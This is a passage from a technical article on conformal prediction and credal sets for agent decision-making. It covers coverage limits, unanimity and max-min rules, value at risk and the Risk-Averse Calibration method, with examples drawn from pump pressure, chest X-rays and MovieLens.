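Suppose the true burst probability at the raised setting is 1% in every situation, so raising the pumps is the right decision every day. Now imagine a second world in which a fifth of all situations have a burst probability of just over 5% and the rest have none. The average is still about 1%, and without repeated situations the data look the same. The interval may miss the true probability in at most 10% of cases in this second world. Even if all of those misses fall in the dangerous fifth, the interval contains a value above 5% in half of the dangerous cases. Since the agent can't tell the dangerous cases from the others,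 it gets such intervals at least half of the time in both worlds. The unanimity rule therefore blocks raising the pumps at least half of the time in the first world, even though raising them is always right there.

In general, if the agent acts only when every probability in the set is at most τ, and the true probability t is below τ, the agent can act in at most a fraction ατ/t of cases. For the pumps, τ is 5%.

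| True burst probability | Share of days on which the agent can raise, α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No limit | No limit | 25% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 4% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 1.25% |

These are upper limits, and no amount of data can raise them.

The example also assumed that the loss from a burst is known and limited. If losses have no upper limit, no distribution-free method can achieve even the much more modest aim of giving an interval of finite expected length for the average loss over all situations together. This follows from a theorem that R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage published in 1956. A loss with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from the data, and if it is big enough, it can change the average by any amount.

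### How the two results are linked

Failing to cover the single case is nearly the same as failing to cover the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this by treating a miss, where the prediction set excludes the true outcome, as an event with its own probability. The set has conditional coverage exactly when that probability is at most α in every situation, so checking coverage in a single situation means learning a probability in the underlying model.

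They use the link to construct a procedure. Suppose a method produced intervals for event probabilities and was wrong only 1% of the time. The utility could apply it to the misses of its own prediction sets. The agent would use the ordinary set where the whole interval for the miss probability lay below 5%, and a set containing every pressure elsewhere. In any group that makes up at least 20% of days, the interval would be wrong on at most 5% of days, since 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. Adding the certified miss probability of at most 5% gives a miss rate of no more than 10% in every such group. If the intervals were also short, the utility would seldom need the fallback, and it would still have the protection for arbitrary groups that Barber and colleagues showed to require much larger prediction sets.

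Conformal prediction avoids these problems because outcomes eventually become visible. Lee and Barber (2021) point out in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that anyone can test a prediction set on held-out cases by counting how often it contains the outcome. But nobody observes a probability. The utility's records show whether a pipe burst last Tuesday, but not how likely it had been to burst.

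### When situations repeat

The proof with the fixed list fails when the same situation occurs more than once. Two cases in the same situation have different outcomes half of the time if a fair coin decides each outcome, but never if the list determines them. With enough repeats, we can use the data to tell chance from fixed labels.

The burst probability is easiest to bound when there are only a few possible situations. If the pump setting were all that mattered, and days were independent, 45 days with raised pumps and no burst would be enough to put the burst probability below 5% with 90% confidence, because a probability of 5% or more would produce such a run less than 10% of the time. The utility could also apply this calculation to its real situations by grouping all raised days together, but it would then bound only the average burst probability over those days. An agent that applied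 the unanimity rule to that average might raise the pumps on a hot day when the burst probability was 40%.

Lee and Barber analysed the range between a short list of possible situations and a continuum. Suppose there are M equally probable situations and n past cases. If M is much larger than n², repeats are so rare that the problem is as hard as the continuous one. If M is much smaller than n², the width of the intervals can shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and the best possible width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). For a fixed M, halving the width takes four times as many cases.

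The dividing line is n² because the number of pairs of cases grows with the square of the number of cases. With 1,000 past days and 10,000 possible situations, we expect about 50 matching pairs, although roughly 90% of the situations have never come up. Lee and Barber's method starts with a guess, perhaps from a neural network, at the probability of a burst in each situation. It uses the repeated situations to estimate the average error of the guess, then adds a margin based on that error to the guess in every situation, including those that have never come up. Coverage holds however bad the guess is, but the intervals are short only if the guess is good.

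The lower bound on width stays the same even if the user knows exactly how often each situation occurs, because the difficulty lies entirely in how outcomes depend on the situation. The bound depends on the number of situations that make up most of the probability, which can be far smaller than the number of conceivable ones. For example, demand, temperature and tank level may have a million conceivable combinations, while a few thousand account for nearly every day.

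For inputs that never repeat, the alternative is to assume that similar situations have similar probabilities, which rules out both the spike and the list. If the burst probability can change only at a limited rate as conditions change, days with similar conditions can stand in for repeats, and the intervals shrink as data accumulate. They shrink more slowly when there are more inputs. In the simplest case, where the user knows the maximum rate of change, halving the error takes about eight times as much data with one input and about 4,000 times as much with ten. The user also has to supply the degree of smoothness. A method that guarantees coverage down to some minimum smoothness can't, in general, produce shorter intervals when the probability is smoother than that, because the extra smoothness can't be confirmed from the data.

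A parametric family, such as a fixed type of curve relating demand to the probability of a burst, is a stronger assumption but needs far less data. Halving the error then takes only about four times as many cases, whatever the number of inputs. However, the guarantee no longer holds if the true curve is of another type.

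## Building sets of models by adding assumptions or data

Barber's theorem applies when the data contain only outcomes and nothing restricts the probabilities behind them. A useful set of models with a guaranteed error rate becomes possible if either condition changes. For example, an agent may have past cases in which the model was visible, or its designer may know the model's form but not its parameter values. Some statisticians also derive sets of distributions from ordinary conformal prediction, with no extra data or assumptions, but it is much less clear what those sets guarantee.

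### Past cases with known distributions

The rank argument works for any quantity observed in past cases. If each past case came with the true probability distribution over its outcomes, conformal prediction could cover that distribution instead of the outcome. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) does this for classification, where the outcome is one of a few labels.

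They train a predictor g that turns a situation x into a distribution over the labels. The score of a calibration case is the distance between the predicted distribution g(x) and the true one. One choice of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The k-th smallest score is the threshold q, as before, and the set for a new situation contains every distribution within q of the prediction. Exchangeability then gives

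> P(the set contains the true distribution for the new situation) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee is still an average over situations, but it covers the probabilities that the unanimity rule needs. In a variant, the predictor assigns a probability to each candidate distribution, and the score depends on the candidate's relative likelihood, much like the measure of fit that Löhr and colleagues used. Here, however, the threshold comes from calibration data instead of the designer's choice.

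The main experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The shares of the three answers served as the true distribution. Of 3,113 pairs, the researchers used 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. Over ten random splits, average coverage met or exceeded the target.

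The shares among 100 people are only estimates, so the guarantee covers the estimated shares. To cover the true shares, Javanmardi and colleagues assume that, in every situation, the error in the shares changes the score by less than some ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The user then calibrates at a stricter miss rate, (α − δ)/(1 − δ), and adds ε to the threshold.

This correction can make the interval too wide to be useful. With two labels and 100 judgments per case, the observed share is within about 0.1 of the true one at least 95% of the time, so ε is about 0.1 and δ is 0.05. For 90% coverage, the user calibrates at a miss rate of about 5.3% and widens the interval by 0.1 on each side. If the labels were "burst" and "no burst", the upper end of the interval for "burst" would always be at least 10%, so the pump agent, whose limit is 5%, could never raise the setting.

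In simulations where the true distributions were known, the uncorrected sets covered them in almost every setting, even when each distribution was estimated from a single draw. But a single draw is just an outcome, so the method is then ordinary conformal prediction and Barber's theorem applies. The thresholds were largest with one draw per case and shrank as the number of draws rose to 100.

An agent can get such data only in some settings. Many people can label the same sentence, and a simulator can run the same situation a thousand times, although the set then covers the simulator's probabilities rather than the world's. The water utility can observe each day only once. Even with human labels, the share of people who choose each label is the right probability only if the decision depends on people's answers.

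### Past systems with estimated dynamics

A model can also be visible because the agent's designers have watched many similar systems. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) considers engineers who must choose a controller for a new design, such as a wing of a certain shape, before anyone has built it. The paper assumes linear dynamics, so the model is a pair of matrices, A and B. The next state is A times the current state plus B times the control input, possibly with noise.

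The engineers estimate A and B for each past design by least squares from a record of how the system moved. They train a neural network to predict the two matrices from the design. The score is the size of the error matrix, measured by the most it can stretch any unit vector, and the conformal set is a ball of matrices around the prediction for the new design. The controller minimises the worst cost over the ball, which is the max-min rule applied to costs. If the ball contains the true dynamics with probability 1 − α, then with at least that probability the extra cost, compared with the best controller for the true dynamics, stays under a bound that shrinks as the ball does.

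The past dynamics are also estimates here, so covering the true dynamics requires a further condition. Patel and colleagues prove coverage for normally distributed estimation errors, provided that for each design the true dynamics are more likely to lie just inside the edge of the ball than just outside it. This is plausible when the network predicts well, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free.

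They tested the method on five simulated systems, using 1,000 past designs (200 of them for calibration) and 1,000 new ones. The extra cost in the table is the median over cases where the controller kept the system stable.

| System | Extra cost | Share of cases in which the controller was unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.1% | 26.7% |
| Load positioning | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| Rotary pendulum | 14.6% | 66.6% |
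| Direct-current microgrid | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Nuclear plant | 24.1% | 55.5% |

Most rival methods did worse on both measures, though a standard robust controller was unstable on only 6.5% of the microgrids.

The instability probably comes from the optimisation, since checks showed that the coverage was as intended. A controller that stabilises every system in the ball can fail only when the ball misses the true dynamics. However, the convergence proof assumes that the controllers stay stabilising for the whole ball, and the paper notes that there is no known efficient way to enforce this. For some balls, there may be no single controller that stabilises every member. Coverage of the true model therefore protects an agent only if it can find an action that is safe under all the models in the set.

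Each calibration case is also now a whole system rather than a day. If the utility's supplier had installed pumps in 99 towns, it could use them to cover the dynamics of the hundredth, provided the towns were exchangeable. A miss rate of 0.005 would require 199 such towns. A manufacturer with a large fleet may have that many cases, but an agent that has run only one system has none.

### A known form with unknown parameters

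Suppose instead that the designer knows the form of the model. Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye (2024), in *From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions*, assume that each outcome is

> Y = f_θ(X) + noise,

where the function f is known up to its parameters θ. Nobody has to know the shape of the noise. The designer only has to supply a number b such that, in every situation, the noise is zero or above with probability at least b, and zero or below with probability at least b. If the noise has a median of zero everywhere, b is 0.5. More lopsided noise means a smaller b.

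Their method starts with ordinary conformal intervals for outcomes and asks how often such an interval contains the noise-free output f_θ(X) at the true θ. Suppose an interval misses it because the whole interval lies above it. Whenever the noise is zero or negative, which happens with probability at least b, the outcome is below the interval as well. The same holds in reverse for intervals that lie too low. So at least a fraction b of the misses of the noise-free output are also misses of the outcome, and since the outcome is missed with probability at most α,

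> P(the interval contains the noise-free output) ≥ 1 − α/b.

For b = 0.5, the permitted miss rate doubles. This is a worst case, and in 12,000 simulated trials the intervals always covered the noise-free output at least as often as they covered the outcome.

Each interval rules out some parameter values. If the median peak pressure is θ times the pump speed, and the interval at speed 3 runs from 8.4 to 9.6 bar, then θ must be between 2.8 and 3.2. Another interval, from 6.5 to 7.75 bar at speed 2.5, allows values from 2.6 to 3.1. With several parameters, one interval leaves an unbounded strip of possible values, so the method combines intervals at n further inputs. These inputs are easy to obtain because they need no outcomes.

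Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye keep every parameter that fits at least k of the intervals, because keeping only those that fit all of them can leave no coverage guarantee. For example, with n = 30, α = 0.025 and b = 0.5, each interval misses the noise-free output with probability at most 0.05. Adding these bounds over the 30 intervals gives 1.5, so the lower bound on coverage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is no guarantee.

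With k = 23, the vote excludes the true parameter only if eight or more intervals miss. The expected number of misses is at most 1.5, so by Markov's inequality the probability of eight or more is at most 1.5/8, or about 19%, and coverage is at least 81%. This bound holds however the misses depend on one another, which matters because the intervals share one calibration sample and may all be too narrow together.

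The bound is much better if the inputs are independent and the intervals come from split conformal prediction, because coverage then follows the Beta distribution across calibration samples. The last column below applies this result to 999 independent calibration cases.

| Intervals a parameter must fit, out of 30 | Guaranteed coverage, any dependence | Guaranteed coverage, split conformal |
|---|---|---|
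| 30 | None | 22% |
| 28 | 50% | 81% |
| 26 | 70% | 98% |
| 23 | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Without such knowledge, the vote can't achieve higher coverage than a single interval. To guarantee 95% coverage, the designer would have to keep every parameter that fits at least one of the 30 intervals.

The experiments use simulated linear data, since nobody knows the true parameters of real systems. The target was 90% coverage, but the split conformal version achieved 99.6% to 100% under four kinds of noise, with both 3 and 40 parameters. It did so even though the researchers chose k on the more optimistic assumption that the intervals cover the noise-free output as often as they cover the outcome.

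Such high coverage comes from large regions. With three parameters, 20 training points and normally distributed noise, the interval for a single parameter was 6.4 wide on average. The simulation drew the true parameter values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so an interval of that width around zero would contain nearly all of them. A rival method that requires symmetric noise gave a width of 7.5 on the same data. When the noise contained outliers, the rival method's width was 139, compared with 12.3 for the conformal version.

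More parameters make the problem harder. Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye (2024) used a similar vote in an earlier paper, *Finite Sample Confidence Regions for Linear Regression Parameters Using Arbitrary Predictors*, but with cruder intervals, each running from the prediction to the actual outcome. They point out that if the vote requires fewer intervals than there are parameters, the region is either unbounded or empty.

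An empty region suggests that the assumed form is wrong. When the researchers added a wave to a linear relationship and gave the predictor access to it, no linear model could pass the conformal vote in any of 200 trials. The designer has to plan for an empty region because the unanimity rule, taken literally, would then approve every action, since there are no models to rule any out. A nonempty region doesn't confirm the assumed form, so the agent can't rely on getting a warning when the form is wrong.

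The region is also incomplete for the pump decision because it covers θ, which fixes the median peak if b is 0.5, but not the distribution of the noise. An agent that knew the median peak at the raised setting was exactly 9.0 bar would still not know whether pressure exceeds 10 bar on 1% of days or 40%. To get a set of complete models, the designer must assume something about the noise or calibrate its spread separately.

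### Reading a prediction set as a credal set

Conformal prediction gives every possible outcome a p-value, and the prediction set contains the outcomes whose p-value is above α. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, use the p-values to assign a number to every event:

> Upper probability of an event = the largest p-value of any outcome in it.

The lower probability of an event is one minus the upper probability of its opposite. An upper probability of this kind is called a possibility measure. Some outcome must have a p-value of 1, which is true for the pumps because the forecast itself has an error of zero.

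With the utility's 99 past errors and a forecast of 9.0 bar, a peak of 9.9 bar has a p-value of 10/100, and higher peaks have smaller p-values. The upper probability of a peak of 9.9 bar or more is therefore 10%. The upper probability of a peak above 10.3 bar is 2%, and no event can have an upper probability below 1%.

Cella and Martin prove a property they call strong validity: for any event, the probability that it happens and has an upper probability of at most α is no more than α. If the event happens, it contains the outcome, so the outcome's p-value is no larger than the event's upper probability. If that upper probability is at most α, the outcome's p-value is too, which is exactly when the prediction set excludes the outcome.

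Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, turn this into a credal set, the set of all distributions that give no event more than its upper probability. They then find the smallest set of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α, called an imprecise highest density region. This region is the conformal prediction set, so one can go from a prediction set to a set of models and back without losing anything.

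Caprio and colleagues conclude that their credal set contains the true data-generating process, citing a result that the upper probability is the tightest bound of its kind on that process. This conclusion does not follow for the credal set that an agent computes from its actual data, which can be checked using their own example.

In the example, the 100 past cases are 20 A's, 30 B's and 50 C's, and rarer labels get higher scores. The p-values are 21/101 for A, 51/101 for B and 1 for C. The credal set contains all distributions that give A a probability of at most 21/101 and give A and B together at most 51/101. It therefore excludes every distribution that gives A a probability of 25%, although such a distribution would produce 20 or fewer A's in about 15% of samples of that size. It includes the distribution under which C is certain, even though the 50 past A's and B's rule that distribution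 out.

Suppose the true probabilities are exactly 20%, 30% and 50%. The credal set contains them only if a sample of 100 has at least 20 A's and at least 50 A's and B's combined. That happens in only about a third of samples, and larger samples don't raise the share.

The reason is that coverage is an average over calibration samples, while an agent has only one. Caprio and colleagues show that a distribution belongs to the credal set exactly when it gives the prediction set its nominal probability at every α. The true distribution does this only if the agent's sample was lucky at every level at once. If outcomes are continuous and independent, there is no situation to take into account, and the score is fixed in advance, the probability of this is 1/(n + 1) for n past cases, by a classical theorem on ordered random numbers. With 99 past cases, the credal set contains the true distribution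 1% of the time.

Cella and Martin prove that if a set of models contains the true model, the highest probability that any member assigns to an event is a strongly valid upper probability. The converse fails, so an agent can have strongly valid upper probabilities without having the true model in its set.

The credal set also doesn't change what the agent does. Raising the pumps when every distribution in the set gives a burst a probability of 5% or less is the same as raising them when the 95% prediction set contains no pressure above the limit. Under this rule, strong validity guarantees that the agent raises the pumps and a burst follows on at most 5% of all days. If the agent raises the pumps on only one day in ten, half of those days could still end in a burst.

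### Calibrating with a credal set already in hand

Recent work builds better prediction sets from credal sets, which often come from an ensemble of neural networks that disagree. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a predictor that guarantees probabilities of 0.6 to 0.7 for label A, 0.3 to 0.4 for B and 0 to 0.1 for C. For every distribution within these bounds, the set {A, B} contains the label with probability at least 0.9. This is conditional coverage, and it follows from the assumption that the credal set contains the true distribution.

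Their Bernoulli prediction sets extend this by including each label with a chosen probability. These probabilities minimize the expected size of the set while keeping coverage at least 1 − α under every distribution in the credal set. For 95% coverage in the example, the set always includes A and B and includes C half of the time. Under the worst-case distribution, A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so coverage is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1/2 = 0.95.

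If the credal set's validity can't be guaranteed, Javanmardi and colleagues calibrate the sets to reach the desired conditional coverage with high probability. But this requires the true label distribution for each calibration case, which is the same data problem as in the ChaosNLI experiment.

The method in *CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) needs only ordinary outcomes. It fits a Bayesian model and draws many parameter values from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the training data. Each value gives an interval for the outcome. The method discards the most extreme endpoints and takes the range that the rest span. It discards fewer endpoints where training data are scarce. Split conformal prediction then moves both ends of this range by a single margin to give the final interval marginal coverage.

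On 12 standard data sets, the intervals reached their 90% target. On most of them, the intervals widened more for unusual cases than those of rival methods did. On a small data set on concrete strength, intervals for outliers were 15% longer than those for typical cases, while a common conformal method made them 17% shorter. An agent with such intervals would be more careful in unfamiliar situations, as one would want from a model set.

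The guarantee, however, covers only outcomes. If all the Bayesian models are wrong, the margin corrects the interval for the outcome but not the models themselves. An agent that applied the unanimity rule to the models inside CREDO would therefore have no guarantee on the error rate of its decisions.

### A Bayesian threshold

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues covers the true model and needs only ordinary outcomes. It assumes that the designer has listed the candidate theories and given the true one some initial probability, or prior. If the cut-off for staying in the set is below δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step.

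The argument tracks the inverse of the probability that the agent gives to the true theory. Each new observation multiplies this quantity by the probability that the agent's mixture of theories gave to the observation, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it. When the true theory generates the data, this factor averages at most 1, so the quantity does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior.

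In the urn example, the choice of δ determines the size of the set, as the choice of α does in conformal prediction. The 60%, 50% and 20% models each start with a prior of one third. After nine black balls in fifteen draws, the 20% model has a probability of about 0.0019. For δ = 0.05 the cut-off is just under 0.0167, so the agent drops the model and takes the bet. For δ = 0.005 the cut-off is just under 0.00167, so the agent keeps the model, and so it declines the bet.

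Each theory predicts the next observation from the full history, including the agent's own actions, so the guarantee holds at every step however the agent chooses its actions. The argument does not require exchangeability. Conformal prediction needs modification to keep its guarantee in this setting.

In return, the designer's list of theories must include a true one. If the urn held 30% black balls, none of the three models would be true and the theorem would not apply. Flexible models reduce this risk but do not restore a distribution-free guarantee. Cella and Martin tried a Bayesian model that can adapt to any distribution given enough data. With 20 observations from a bell curve, its 90% prediction intervals covered 88% of new outcomes, but with 20 from a distribution with very heavy tails, they covered only 73%.

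## Acting on a prediction set

An agent without a trustworthy set of models can still apply the unanimity rule to outcomes. Write u(a, y) for the utility of action a when the outcome is y, and C(x) for the prediction set in situation x. The rule becomes:

> Leave a₀ for a only if u(a, y) ≥ u(a₀, y) for every outcome y in C(x).

The pump agent followed this rule by raising the setting only if no pressure in the set was above 10 bar. An action that satisfies the rule has an expected utility at least as high as the status quo's under every model that puts all its probability inside the set.

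### What coverage guarantees

Suppose the agent leaves the status quo and does worse than it would have done by staying. Then the actual outcome is one for which a is worse than a₀. The agent acted because the set contained no such outcome, so the set must have missed. Hence

> P(the agent acts and does worse) ≤ P(the set misses the outcome) ≤ α.

The argument works for any utilities and any predictor, however inaccurate. If several alternatives pass the test against the same set, the agent can choose among them in any way and the bound still holds. The bound also holds when the set is empty, because every action then passes the test but the set always counts as a miss. A sensible agent would keep the status quo in that case.

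The catch, as with strong validity, is that α is a share of all occasions, including those on which the agent stays put. Among the occasions on which it acts, the bound is much weaker:

> P(the agent does worse, given that it acts) ≤ α / P(the agent acts).

With a miss rate of 10% and an agent that acts 20% of the time, half of its actions can turn out worse than doing nothing. Suppose that on 80 of 100 days the set extends above 10 bar and contains the true peak, so the agent keeps the normal pump setting. On the other 20 days the whole set lies below 10 bar and the agent raises the pumps, but on ten of them the peak passes the 10 bar limit and a pipe bursts. The set contains the true peak on the remaining ten, so coverage is still exactly 90%.

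This case is extreme, but there is reason to expect a milder form of it. The agent acts when the forecast is low, and some forecasts are low because the predictor has made a mistake. The set is therefore more likely to look safe on days when the predictor underestimates the peak.

If the utility wants no more than 5% of its raises to go wrong, it has to account for how often it raises when choosing α. The last column of the table gives the smallest calibration sample that allows a finite threshold at that α.

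| Share of days on which the agent acts | α needed to keep bad actions below 5% of actions | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 39 |
| 20% | 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 399 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1,999 |

The utility can use forecasts alone to estimate how often the agent would act. But a smaller α enlarges the sets, so the agent acts less often, which requires an even smaller α. For some predictors, this cycle continues until the agent never acts.

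### Unanimity and max-min

Most of the literature on acting with prediction sets uses the max-min rule instead, which picks the action with the best worst case over the set. The two rules can disagree. Suppose the set contains two outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A max-min agent takes the alternative, because 1 is better than 0. An agent that requires unanimity refuses, because the alternative is worse if outcome 1 occurs.

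Any alternative that passes the unanimity test also ranks at least level with the status quo under max-min. Passing the test means doing at least as well as the status quo for every outcome in the set, including the outcome that is worst for the alternative. The status quo does no worse at that outcome than in its own worst case, so the alternative's worst case is at least as good as the status quo's. The table shows that an alternative can rank at least level under max-min and still fail the unanimity test.

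If a prediction set has coverage 1 − α, then with at least that probability a max-min agent's utility is no lower than the worst case it computed, which is 1 in the table. Coverage does not guarantee that the agent will do better than the status quo. If outcome 1 occurs 95% of the time, the agent does worse than the status quo in those cases and averages 3.85 instead of 4.75, even though the prediction set always contains the true outcome.

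If the status quo has a fixed value and there is only one alternative, unanimity and max-min give the same choice, except possibly when the alternative's worst case equals that value. This applies to the pump agent, because the normal setting is worth 0 every day. With several alternatives, an agent can combine the rules by discarding every option that fails unanimity and then choosing among the rest by max-min. This keeps the bound on how often the agent acts and does worse than the status quo, and adds a floor on the value of the option it chooses.

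### Value at risk

To justify maximising a utility floor that may fail with probability α, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, start from value at risk, a measure common in finance. The value at risk of an action is the largest utility ν that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α. For example, raising the pumps might have a utility of 1 if the pipes hold and −19 if one bursts. At α = 0.05, its value at risk is 1 when the probability of a burst is 4%, but −19 when that probability is 6%.

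Simeone proves that, for a single situation with known probabilities, an action's value at risk equals its highest worst-case utility across all sets of outcomes with probability at least 1 − α. The best such set contains every outcome where the action's utility is at least its value at risk.

Without known probabilities, nobody can guarantee this for each situation separately. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use an average version. A policy a(x) comes with a utility certificate ν(x), a promised minimum that may vary with the situation, and the two must satisfy

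> P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible. They prove two results about it.

The first result concerns an agent that knows only that its prediction sets have marginal coverage of 1 − α, with α below one half. The agent wants the policy with the best average certificate under the least favourable distribution compatible with that coverage. In that distribution, every case could be the same situation x, and the outcome could always be the member of C(x) that is worst for the chosen action. No policy can then certify more than the max-min value for x. The max-min rule certifies at least the lowest max-min value across situations under every compatible distribution, so no policy has a better worst case. However, max-min is not the only reasonable rule, because the comparison depends entirely on the hardest situation, and a policy that departs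 from max-min in easier ones can tie with it.

The second, more surprising result is that for this objective, an agent that sees only a prediction set can do as well as one that knows the full distribution. Given the best policy a and certificate ν that full knowledge allows, we can define C(x) as the set of all outcomes y for which u(a(x), y) is at least ν(x). This set covers the outcome exactly when the certificate holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. The max-min rule over C(x) then certifies at least ν(x). Conversely, applying max-min to any set with this coverage yields a policy and a certificate. The best achievable average is therefore the same with a set as with the full distribution, provided the set is designed for the decision at hand.

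### Risk-Averse Calibration

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), builds such sets from data. It works with any predictor that assigns a probability to each outcome in a finite list.

1. For a situation x and a coverage level t, find the action whose utility is highest at the level it reaches with probability t, according to the predictor. Call that utility θ(x, t). It falls, or stays level, as t rises.
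2. Choose the coverage level for x by maximising θ(x, t) + βt. The number β is a price on coverage and is the same in every situation.
3. Put into the set every outcome for which the chosen action yields at least θ(x, t).
4. For each candidate outcome of the new case, find the smallest β at which the sets cover a share of at least 1 − α of the calibration cases and the candidate together. Keep the candidate if its own set contains it.

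The last step is a form of full conformal prediction with a fixed predictor, so marginal coverage follows from exchangeability even if the predictor's probabilities are wrong. Better probabilities raise the certificates.

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses. They used 70% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. The utilities were:

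| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Further tests | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT produced these numbers, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept rather than medical advice. The main rival method calibrated the predictor's probabilities and then maximised expected utility. It had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 0.02, RAC chose no action for fewer than 10% of these patients, and its average utility was less than 5% lower than the rival's.

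The predictor must have been rather poor for the gap to be so large. With these utilities, taking no action has the highest expected utility only if the predictor gives "normal" a probability above 54%, so it must have rated most of the COVID-19 patients as more likely healthy than not. Caution would have helped less with a better predictor.

The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from one to five. Recommending a film had a utility equal to its rating minus three, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. At α = 0.05, RAC made 75% fewer recommendations of films that the user rated one or two, and its average utility was 15% lower. Because not recommending has the same utility for every rating, unanimity and max-min lead to the same decision except in ties. The experiment is therefore also a fair test of the cautious rule.

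### When a miss is a disaster

Value at risk doesn't measure how bad outcomes get in the remaining α of cases. If the loss from a burst were 1,900 instead of 19, the value at risk of raising the pumps at a 4% burst probability would still be 1, while the expected utility would fall to about −75. The bound on acting and doing worse has the same limitation, since it counts bad actions regardless of how large their losses are.

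Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the set but return to expected loss. They suppose that an adversary may choose any distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α. The worst expected loss of an action is then

> (worst loss inside the set) + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The agent picks the action that minimises this sum. With α = 0 the rule reduces to max-min.

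For the pumps, the loss relative to the best possible result is 0 for raising the setting without a burst, 1 for staying at normal, and 20 for a burst. When the set looks safe, raising has a worst expected loss of 20α, so the agent should raise only if α is below 5%. With the 90% set from 8.2 to 9.8 bar, the agent raises the setting under both unanimity and max-min. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, it stays at normal, because the worst expected loss from raising is 2, which exceeds the certain loss of 1 from staying at normal.

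They repeated the X-ray experiment with the original utilities converted to losses, and again with the losses for severe mistakes multiplied by ten. For a patient whose set contains only "normal", max-min chooses "no action" at every α. Under the higher losses, "no action" has a worst expected loss of 100α and "further tests" has one of 6, so the new rule switches to tests once α exceeds 6%. Under the original losses, "no action" has a worst expected loss of only 10α, so the rule would switch only if α exceeded 60%, which is too high to be reasonable.

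The results fit this arithmetic. With ordinary losses, the new method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. With the tenfold losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while the new method almost eliminated critical mistakes and kept a stable average loss, close to that of maximising expected utility. In a toy driving task built from road images, RAC's losses began to rise at an α of about 0.03.

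The derivation assumes conditional coverage, which conformal prediction cannot guarantee without further assumptions. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage, where only the experiments support it. The rule also requires a value for the worst loss outside the set. If that loss is unbounded for every action except the status quo, and the set omits any outcome, the agent keeps the status quo.

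### What a set leaves out

A prediction set does not show how likely each of its members is. If a patient's set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the max-min choice is further tests, regardless of the two probabilities. Under expected utility, the best choice is no action if the probability of COVID-19 is below 43%, quarantine if it is above 50%, and further tests only in between.

Kiyani and colleagues' equivalence theorem shows that an agent that cares about value at risk loses nothing by discarding the predictor's probabilities once RAC has used them to build the set. An agent that wants the highest average utility still needs the probabilities, as Simeone notes. In practice the choice between sets and probabilities is less clear, because good probabilities are hard to get. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the data needed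 to calibrate a predictor can grow exponentially with the number of possible labels.

Hullman and colleagues focus mainly on people who receive prediction sets, such as a doctor who sees a list of possible diagnoses. They argue that a set alone does not determine what a person should do to get the best average result. Max-min determines a choice only for people who are as averse to risk as the rule assumes, which may be reasonable in some medical decisions.

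Studies have found that people also use sets in other ways. Some form their own judgment first and then check whether the set contains it. Others start with the set to narrow the options they consider. Clinicians in one interview study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, which is close to the unanimity rule.

The coverage rate is an average over all cases and calibration samples, so a person can also go wrong by reading it as a probability for the case at hand. Suppose a doctor thinks three conditions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees a 95% set containing only the last two. It would be a mistake to divide 95% between those two in the ratio of two to one and leave 5% for the first, because this patient's set may be much less reliable than the average. The doctor may also have examined the patient and noticed signs that the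 predictor does not use, and the guarantee does not apply separately to patients who share those signs.

The measured benefits for people are modest. In an image-labelling study that Hullman and colleagues cite, prediction sets helped most on unfamiliar kinds of image, where people were about 4 percentage points more accurate than with a plain list of the model's top guesses and their scores. An automated agent applies its rule consistently, so the theorems describe its behaviour better than a doctor's.

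### Guarantees for each action

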